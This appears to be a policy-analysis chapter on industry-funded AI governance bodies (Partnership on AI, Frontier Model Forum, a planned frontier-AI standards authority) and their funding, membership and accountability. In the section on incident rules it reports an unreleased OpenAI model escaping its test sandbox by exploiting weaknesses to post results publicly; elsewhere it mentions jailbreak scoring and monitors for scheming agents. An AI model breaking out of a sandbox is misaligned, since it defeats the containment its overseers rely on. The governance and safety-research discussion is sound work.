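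Foundations often give money for a stated purpose, and Humanity AI's grant is for transparency and accountability. Foundations' growing share of the funding could give them more say over the agenda, though they do not sell AI. The nearly equal shares in 2025 resemble the Health Effects Institute's matched funding, but no known rule makes one half depend on the other. Foundations also have less reason than a regulator to want evidence that companies would dislike.

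### Writing the synthetic media framework

The Partnership's best-documented guidance concerns synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly altered. Its first large project on the subject was overseeing the governance of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook's competition to build software that could recognise such material. In February 2023 the Partnership published its guidance, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*.

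Partnership staff led work on the framework, and more than 50 organisations took part. An encyclopedia entry, *Partnership on AI*, describes a year-long process that included start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations, advocacy groups, academics and members of the public who sent comments. The framework addresses organisations that build the tools, create media with them or distribute the results. It covers consent, telling audiences how media was made or changed, and the difference between responsible and harmful uses.

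Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch. Seven were companies (Adobe, Bumble, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia and TikTok) and two were public broadcasters, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada. The only civil-society group was WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. By the end of the year, 18 organisations had signed. More than 50 had helped to develop the text, so contributing evidently did not commit an organisation to following the framework.

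Signers of the voluntary framework agreed to bring their practices into line with it and to write a case study of how they had applied it. By the end of 2024 the Partnership had published 16 case studies, including one about its own work. The first set dealt mainly with transparency, consent and harmful or responsible uses, and the second with labels and other ways of telling audiences that AI was involved. The BBC, for example, described using AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed to stay anonymous. The last three, from Google and the civil-society groups Meedan and Code for Africa, followed in 2025.

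All 18 signers therefore delivered something, a much better response than the German NanoKommission got, when BASF was the only company to endorse its principles by name. But each signer described its own conduct, and the annual reports mention no outside check on these accounts. A company could presumably choose an example that made it look good. The case studies can show how an organisation thought through a difficult choice, but they are poor evidence of how it usually behaves.

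Governments have also used the Partnership's work, so it matters who helped write its guidance. The Partnership's 2024 report lists citations in three documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, and in publications from four other parts of the US government.

### What participants told a Partnership employee

Leibowicz's 2025 study, *Regulating Reality*, is the fullest account of how the framework and the detection competition worked in practice. Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part (seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media) and 10 policymakers who had not.

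Leibowicz was a full-time employee of the Partnership at the time, had worked there since it began, and had led both projects. The study was part of a doctorate at Oxford, done in Leibowicz's own time, and the Partnership had no editorial control over it. Leibowicz discloses all this, along with professional relationships with many of the interviewees. That closeness probably gave access to details an outsider would have missed, but it may also have discouraged blunt criticism. Several people declined to take part because of employer constraints. The sample also came from organisations willing to join such projects, so it provides little evidence about those that stay away.

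Even so, some answers were critical. An interviewee from civil society called the Partnership "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was just enough distance between the two, because the Partnership would lose its place if it did too much for industry. This is a plausible limit on the influence of money, since a forum that loses its critics loses much of its value to sponsors. However, it works only if critics are willing to leave and people notice when they do.

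An industry interviewee said that voluntary commitments were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they helped to show what the signers wanted. Others, including policymakers, thought that voluntary guidance could prepare the way for regulation by testing ideas. The industry interviewee had as little need as anyone in these groups to flatter voluntary guidance, so that criticism deserves some weight.

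The participants learned from one another about the technology. Several were surprised by how poorly detection software and watermarks worked. Many concluded that a label indicating only whether AI was involved would not help audiences much, because AI can make harmless changes and people can deceive without it. They generally wanted to improve labels rather than abandon them. These conclusions were useful to companies that had been treating the problem as mainly technical, but the study could not establish how much the conclusions changed any product.

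There is some evidence of changed practice elsewhere. The Partnership's 2023 report says that OpenAI, when developing GPT-4, committed to the Partnership's guidelines on hiring data workers, who label and check material for training AI. The report does not describe how those workers fared afterwards.

### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, about a year after joining. It had never expected voluntary principles to be enough. *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* called ethical principles a first step that had to be followed by binding safeguards.

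In a polite resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had hoped to change how companies behaved, but "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also found the Partnership's publications of little use to its own work, because members with radically different views could not agree on strong positions.

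The clearest disagreement was over facial recognition. Access Now wanted an outright ban on it and on other biometric systems that enable mass surveillance. It favoured fixed limits and human rights assessments over an approach based on ethics or weighing risks, and concluded that it could not reconcile the Partnership's publications with its views. More governments were becoming open to bans, so it preferred to spend its effort on them.

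The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) notes that the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as well as the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans on it.

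Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be the right body to take a position. Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as evidence of progress. Lyons also said that work on fairness had influenced some companies, but declined to name the organisations involved.

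The reply about time was reasonable, but the evidence was weak. Facebook's participation in a competition it had organised itself hardly shows that the Partnership had changed the company's behaviour. Amazon and Microsoft had announced pauses in selling facial recognition to American police that June, during mass protests. These pauses fit Access Now's view that it could achieve more by working elsewhere.

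### Whether money was the complaint

Money was at most a background cause of Access Now's resignation. The resignation letter does not mention funding, and companies were already paying when the group joined. During its year of membership, Access Now lowered its estimate of what it could achieve there. A group with that view would leave even if membership required only staff time.

Different funding would probably not have satisfied Access Now on facial recognition. Even with only foundation money, the Partnership would still have been seeking agreement between companies that sold the technology and groups that wanted to ban it. Germany's NanoKommission had public money and still made no joint recommendation on labelling or a product register.

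Funding may still have affected which subjects the Partnership was willing to take on. It did take positions on other policy questions, opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants before trial and asking governments to create special visas for AI researchers. Neither position threatened its founders' businesses as directly as a ban on facial recognition would have, and easier visas would have helped them hire. Lyons also said that the Partnership had done no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies, although it had started a project on sharing AI's economic benefits.

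One would expect this pattern if the Partnership was avoiding offence to its funders, but also if it spoke only where most of its members agreed, because the companies were members as well as funders. The public record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It was also hard for outsiders to investigate, because the Partnership rarely said which members had contributed to a policy paper.

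### Why other groups stay

WITNESS joined for reasons similar to Access Now's original ones. In *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*, Gregory hoped to bring marginalised people into the development of AI and to work on deepfakes, facial recognition and content moderation. WITNESS later signed the synthetic media framework, and its representative Jacobo Castellanos welcomed the chance to set ethical limits early in the technology's development to benefit journalists and human rights defenders.

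The difference may lie in what each group wanted from companies. WITNESS needed the makers of video tools to change their designs, for example so that a genuine recording of an abuse remained credible, and it could hardly achieve that without talking to them. Access Now wanted governments to ban a product, and the companies selling it were unlikely to help.

The ACLU campaigned for bans on facial recognition while belonging to the Partnership. Bhandari, who sat on a Partnership safety committee before joining the board, called the Partnership's 2023 guidance on releasing large AI models a "critical contribution to public discussion". Membership did not require the ACLU to give up its campaign, so a group could treat the Partnership as one forum among several. United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers, likewise endorsed the Partnership's guidelines on AI and jobs while warning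 of wealth built "off the backs of working people".

Most of these endorsements come from the Partnership's own annual reports, where it naturally publishes the favourable ones. The groups' continued membership is only somewhat better evidence that they find it worthwhile, since non-profit partners pay no dues and can stay on the list without doing much.

For a small group, the main burden of taking part is staff time. Free membership does little to ease it, and there is little sign that the Partnership helps in other ways. Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2020)* (2023) appears to show $222,868 in grants for 2020, though it is unclear who received them. In 2024 the Partnership reported no grants, and it paid $5,900 to Bhandari, apparently the only outside director to receive anything.

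### Members and work in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries at the end of 2024, and its 2025 report lists about 140. The Partnership says five more joined in April 2026, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. The 2025 list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, so the Partnership does not include every leading AI developer.

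In 2023, the last year for which it published a breakdown, the Partnership counted 19 industry, 26 academic and 74 civil-society partners. Its civil-society category was broad, including OpenAI; Software.org, a foundation connected with a software trade association; and several think tanks and professional societies.

Every organisation on the 2024 list is also on the 2025 list. But Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which were members in 2020 according to VentureBeat, are missing from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 lists. It is unclear when or why they left. The lists are imperfect, since Meedan and the Future of Life Institute appear in 2023, disappear in 2024 and return in 2025, but an error is unlikely to explain the absence of three prominent rights groups three years in a row.

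In 2025 the Partnership published guidance on involving the people whom AI affects, guidelines on collecting demographic data to detect discrimination, and a report on how little companies disclose about AI's effects on workers. It studied how developers document their models after release, and NIST cited the results. According to the online version of its *Annual Report 2025*, it also set up a steering committee on how businesses use AI. In March 2026 it added an expert group on AI's economic effects.

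Some of these subjects, particularly the treatment of workers, are uncomfortable for the companies that fund the Partnership, so the agenda does not look like a simple case of industrial distraction. But as with the nanotechnology Council, most of the criticism concerns companies in general, and the 2025 report lists no investigation of any particular funder's product.

The Partnership increasingly presents itself as part of civil society. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 "to represent civil society", according to its annual report. It also described itself as a civil-society organisation in its 2026 grant announcement. In the year after the summit, companies provided 80% of its income. If a government invites only a few civil-society representatives to such a meeting, the Partnership could take the place of a group like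 Access Now, which would have argued for a ban.

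## The Frontier Model Forum

Companies hold every seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, compared with about half on the Partnership on AI's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023. Their joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, described an "industry body" that would support safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge about risks with officials, academics and civil society, and help people apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum later dropped the work on applications and now concentrates on large threats to public safety and security, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

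### A business association with six members

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. That section of the US tax code exempts business leagues and chambers of commerce from income tax, provided that they promote the common interests of a line of business and do not pay out profits. Unlike the Partnership on AI, which as a public charity has to show that its financial support is reasonably broad, a business association can get all its funding from a few companies.

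It may also lobby much more freely than a charity. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it does advise governments, and the policy leaves it plenty of room to tell officials what its members prefer. By July 2026 it had sent the US government five sets of comments, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, had testified to a House subcommittee. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, declined to advocate specific policy measures but urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what the law lets companies tell one another. This was sensible advice from someone who runs such a channel, and it was also what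 the member companies would want.

Only AI developers can join the Forum, under conditions set out in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* (2024). A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. A company therefore needs more than money to join, but the Forum itself judges whether an applicant meets the conditions.

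The founders first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which no existing model could do. Under the later definition, a model counts if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so it can qualify even if several newer models are better. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026.

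The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each member. At least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Programmes took 55% of spending in one of those years and 61% in the other, while administration took 42% and 35% respectively. The fee is not public. If the six companies had paid equal shares in 2025, each would have paid $500,000, as much as industry initially gave the nanotechnology Council, and losing one would have cost the Forum a sixth of its income. The three-year commitment makes a sudden departure less likely, but a company with a seat on the board hardly needs to threaten to leave, because it can object to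 a project before the Forum starts it.

### The advisory board that never appeared

In July 2023 the founders planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design "in the coming weeks" and promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. That October, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise of a board, with the same timetable. In May 2024, ten months after the launch, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* still gave the same timetables for the consultation and the board. The planned consultation was now about the Forum's "work" instead of its "design", which suggests that the companies had settled the design.

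By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had made the promise more specific. Its *Our mission* page described a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the field, including academia and civil society, who would inform the Forum's work. Two years later the page mentioned only the operating board of member representatives.

The Forum almost certainly never formed the advisory board. Its December 2025 annual report names the company directors but no advisers. *Publications*, the Forum's dated list of its output and news, includes announcements of a new director, new members and two rounds of grants, but none of an advisory board. The Forum has given no known public explanation. A board may have met in secret, but it could not have reassured anyone outside the Forum.

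Alternatively, the founders may have merged the plan into their research fund. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described an advisory board in almost the same words, but as part of the fund. However, the Forum was still promising a global board of its own on its website in September 2024, five months after the fund announced its first grants.

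It is harder to establish whether the consultation took place. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), Meserole, who became director in October 2023, described meeting "top voices from civil society and academia". No known record shows who they were, what they asked for or whether the Forum changed anything as a result. The launch statement had already settled who could join and given the founding companies the job of writing the charter.

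GIFCT, the technology companies' forum on terrorist content, has an advisory committee with a civil-society majority, but companies still make all its decisions. An advisory board would therefore have been a small concession for the Frontier Model Forum, which gives affected groups even less of a say and so has weaker input legitimacy than GIFCT. The Forum is also a poor test of whether industry funding deters civil-society groups, because no campaign group could meet its entry conditions and none is known to have been invited to advise it. The nanotechnology Council, by contrast, invited three environmental groups, which declined.

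### Guidance on safety practice

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The reports concern frontier AI frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Four reports from 2025 cover different parts of this process.

1. Identify the risks and set thresholds. A company might decide to act once a model could help a novice to make a dangerous virus.
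2. Assess the model's capabilities. Staff could test how well it solves the practical problems that a virologist meets in the laboratory.
3. Put safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it.
4. Bring in third parties to assess the work.

A fifth report, from February 2026, deals with advanced cyber risks.

Most of the second and third steps are technical, and the companies' engineers know more about them than almost anyone else. But setting a threshold also requires judging how much danger the public should accept. The Forum's May 2025 brief on biological thresholds describes an "emerging industry consensus". Agreement among competitors is useful evidence of what they are willing to do, but much weaker evidence that the threshold is low enough.

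Outsiders have an even stronger claim to a say in what companies disclose. In March 2025 the Forum published its member firms' preliminary proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and kept private by the companies. Companies have good reason to withhold results that would help someone build a weapon, but they also have an incentive to withhold results that would embarrass them. Readers who see only the public tier can't tell why a company withheld a result, so someone with no stake in the companies' reputations should help decide what they withhold.

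There is little evidence that the Forum's guidance has changed anything. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. The Forum has only six members, so at least half of those companies are outside it. Its reports may have helped them, but companies had also promised governments such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored five of the Forum's members on how much they disclose about their models, and all five scored in the middle. The index attributes this to major companies wanting to avoid very low rankings but having little incentive to be highly transparent. Forum membership does not seem to provide that incentive.

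In late 2026 the Forum moved from describing practice to writing a common measure. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a way to score jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover, then combine the four scores into a rating. A jailbreak that anyone could find and that produces working attack software would presumably rate far above one that takes an expert weeks to find and yields only textbook information.

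A shared scale would let companies fix the worst problems first and help outside researchers compare their findings. It could also let companies give a reassuringly low rating to a problem that a victim would consider serious. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. It has invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members". The announcement includes statements from representatives of five members welcoming the framework, but none from Meta.

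### Sharing threats and vulnerabilities

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Google's staff discover a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write malicious code, for example, they can send it to the other five companies, whose staff can try it on their own models and repair any that fail before criminals find it.

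The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The update says the exchange supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer, but it does not say how many items they shared, how long they took to fix problems or when members withheld information. GIFCT at least publishes how often it activates its procedure for sharing information during an attack.

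Wider participation could do real damage here, because each new recipient adds a chance of a leak. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six organisations (1 − 0.99^6) and about 26% with thirty (1 − 0.99^30). The 1% is invented, but the risk would clearly rise with the number of organisations. Companies might also report fewer of their own failures if campaigners could read the reports.

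Outsiders could check whether the system works without seeing the jailbreaks. An auditor bound to secrecy could count what each company submitted, measure how long repairs took and publish only the totals. This would make the Forum more accountable at little risk to security.

The founding mandate for this work called for a mechanism linking industry, civil society and government, which is broader than the current arrangement. In February 2026 the Forum planned to extend the exchange first to other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels with governments and others "as needed". Many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government.

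Regulators should not expect to learn about accidents through the Forum. Its slides for a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and advise against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. There is a good argument for this separation, since companies would send fewer warnings if they expected each one to start an official inquiry. But it also means that six competitors could all know about a serious weakness while the public and its regulators did not. Keeping the exchange confidential is therefore much easier to defend where a separate law requires companies to report serious incidents.

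### The AI Safety Fund

The four founding companies and four philanthropic donors launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million for research by outsiders. The donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The fund totals $12 million, according to the latest annual report. There is no public breakdown of how much the companies gave, and the philanthropists are not entirely separate from the companies, because Schmidt used to run Google and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

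At first, the companies left management of the fund to the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, which had help from an advisory committee. The founders said the committee would include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian ran two rounds of applications but closed before the results of the second were announced.

| | First round | Second round |
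|---|---|---|
| Announcement | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| Applicants | By invitation | Open calls, more than 100 proposals |
| Number of grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | About $5.2 million |
| Average grant | $333,000 | $473,000 |
| Manager at the time of the award | Meridian | The Forum |

The open calls gave critics some protection. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity research, which offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000, stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. It also referred applicants to a conflict-of-interest policy. The fund's call on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, had the same clause about critics.

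The restriction on subject matter was more important. From the first round, the money could pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This was practical, because outsiders can't easily test a model they have no access to, but it also kept grantees from using the money to examine models that companies were still developing or using only internally. Companies make some of the most important safety decisions at those stages.

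In the first round, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built a set of 322 questions that tests whether a model can help people solve practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and withheld them until reviewers had considered whether they were too dangerous to publish. A high score on such tests can be bad news for the companies that helped pay for them, because it means a model could assist someone with harmful intentions.

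Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second round of grants. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue aims their users did not intend. The University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do security work with and without AI. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received grants again. Few organisations can do this kind of work and both had delivered what they promised, though repeat awards can be a sign that funders favour researchers whose outlook suits them. None of the 11 project titles concerns discrimination, jobs or the power of AI companies. The fund may therefore be supporting excellent and honest research while leaving out the subjects on which its corporate donors and civil-society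 groups disagree most.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. Proposals for the calls on cybersecurity and agents had been due that January, and the Forum awarded the grants in November. Its announcement mentions "a rigorous review process" but no reviewers, so it is unclear whether Meridian's evaluators or the Forum made the final choices.

According to a surviving copy of the AI Safety Fund website, the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" was a reason for the transfer, because the Forum could match research to new safety priorities. The connection is also a serious drawback for a fund that is supposed to support independent testing of those developers' models, since their employees now oversee the organisation that manages the grants. The transfer followed Meridian's closure, so it does not look like an attempt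 by the companies to seize control, but they could have hired another outside administrator or set up independent scientific committees like those of the Health Effects Institute.

The fund has fairly little money left. The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million before administrative costs. In August 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* still listed only two rounds and reserved the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems. Who chooses the grantees will matter much more if the companies refill the fund.

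The Forum has used outside judgement on at least one sensitive project. It and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, funded a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out a biological procedure. One group could use a leading model and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results, and its review would determine whether and when they were published. This kept dangerous details confidential without letting the companies decide whether to publish an awkward finding.

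### For and against a members-only forum

The best argument for limiting membership to developers is that the Forum handles material few others should see. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* explains that publications on AI and cyberattacks can create security risks, so experts review them before release. The members also know their own models in detail, and six companies can agree on a document faster than a hundred organisations with different aims. Such disagreement helped drive Access Now out of the Partnership on AI.

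When the Forum joined a US government consortium on AI safety in February 2024, it called multi-stakeholder processes "vital" in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. Its founders also promised to support the Partnership on AI. On this view, companies can exchange secrets in one body while civil society participates in others.

That division makes sense for jailbreaks but works less well for guidance, because one of the Forum's main tasks is helping to develop standards. A text that six companies have agreed on in private can become the first draft for a public body, as the DuPont framework on nanomaterials did for the International Organization for Standardization. Civil-society groups may then get to comment, but only after the companies have chosen the terms and thresholds.

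Early critics worried about the companies' motives and their chances of success. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has 'almost zero' chance of achieving goals*, Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum "in principle" but thought it focused on technical approaches at the expense of wider social questions. Devlin also wanted no conflict of interest in research on AI's effects. The Forum's later history mostly supports the concern about social questions, since it has narrowed its scope to public safety and national security. By March 2026 it had added a programme on nuclear risks, but none on work or discrimination.

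Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro that the chance of "diehard competitors" agreeing on a useful solution and getting everyone to adopt it was "practically zero", but hoped they would at least find solutions that governments could enforce. Litan was too pessimistic about agreement, since the companies now share information about vulnerabilities and have written a common rating scale. The doubt about universal adoption has held up better. The Forum can't bind developers outside it, so a safeguard its members adopt doesn't stop someone from using another company's model.

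The Forum could let people from public-health bodies, consumer groups and universities vote on thresholds, on what companies must disclose and on research grants, while restricting vulnerability reports to those who need them to repair their systems. Its arrangements for the laboratory study already come close to this. The companies' reluctance to share decisions about the work is a greater obstacle than the secrecy it requires.

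Some members also want a body with more authority than the Forum. Stan reported in September 2026 that three of the six members were planning one of their own (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

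## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body that would write safety standards for the most capable AI models, including their own. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three belong, the Authority would decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The companies are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers that works under close government supervision. They wanted a government supervisor too, but now plan to start without one.

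### From a federal proposal to a private plan

According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, all three companies published frameworks for federal AI governance in June 2026, and Google's copied FINRA's structure. The idea reached a wider audience on 14 July, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body with federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the body's money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

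The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would submit these models for review voluntarily. Once the tests proved reliable, developers could release a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

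*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) says the body would have at least 30 days with each model during the voluntary stage. Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days before release", which makes 30 days the maximum. A company could presumably comply by handing over a model two days before launch.

Executives who rarely agree welcomed the proposal. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had similar ideas of their own, including outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for a regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

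The administration then drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported that the draft had stalled by 28 August. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, links the proposal's disappearance to separate calls that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang made to the White House in September. Those calls came after the first reports of the stall, so they can't be the whole explanation. According to Stan, the draft never had enough support inside the administration.

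On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's detailed Chinese summary of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, so the administration chose the lack of oversight at least as much as the companies did.

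Five days later, President Trump announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, mainly covers internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord is separate from the Authority, but the six companies will need auditors for the outside audits they have promised, and the Authority plans to decide which auditors qualify.

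By early December 2026, there was no known announcement that the Authority had launched, who would lead it, what it would cost or whether members of the public would have seats. In October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute offered developers in general its expertise for an industry-wide effort on standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

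### What the Authority would do

According to 李's summary, the working group has four main tasks in mind for the Authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

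The third task could make a difference, because many existing promises are so vague that companies can keep them without doing much. A company that has promised to test its models "thoroughly" can decide for itself when to stop. A standard could require it to test the final version of the model, give the testers a minimum amount of time and record every failure. An auditor could then check whether the company had done so.

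Incident rules would also have to define what counts as an incident. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the wider internet. The model had instructions to post its results to a public website, so it spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox and used them to get out. If the Authority required reports only about products on the market, a company could leave out an event like this one.

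The group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. The Center also had trouble keeping a director in 2026. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice for having once worked at Anthropic, and that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. A private tester would face less political pressure but much more pressure from the companies whose models it tested.

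Membership is undecided too. The group does not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These developers could come under the standards later if their models met the Authority's threshold. It is strange to leave open-weight models until later, because testing before release matters most for them. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

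Most of the people being considered for leadership come from government, technology and investment. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at a venture capital firm. 李's list for the senior posts also includes Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg.

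The group has discussed two people for scientific adviser: Beth Barnes, who founded the AI-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI, to which the foundation is closely tied. Nobody on the reported list comes from a consumer, labour or civil-rights group. The list was provisional, and the companies had not yet formally approached everyone on it.

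### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its funding resembles that of the other industry-funded bodies, but federal law gives it powers that none of them has.

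Compulsory membership is the most important of these. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally requires firms that deal in securities with the American public to belong to FINRA. A broker that dislikes a rule can't resign and keep trading, so its fees give it much less leverage than a donor to the Partnership on AI has.

FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms, and the board appoints the public governors. The value of a public majority depends on the rules for who may fill those seats. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities.

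FINRA needs the SEC's approval to put most of its important rules into force. Its staff draft a rule, its board approves the draft, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes it for public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. An investor who thinks a rule favours brokers can therefore complain to a government agency with the power to block it.

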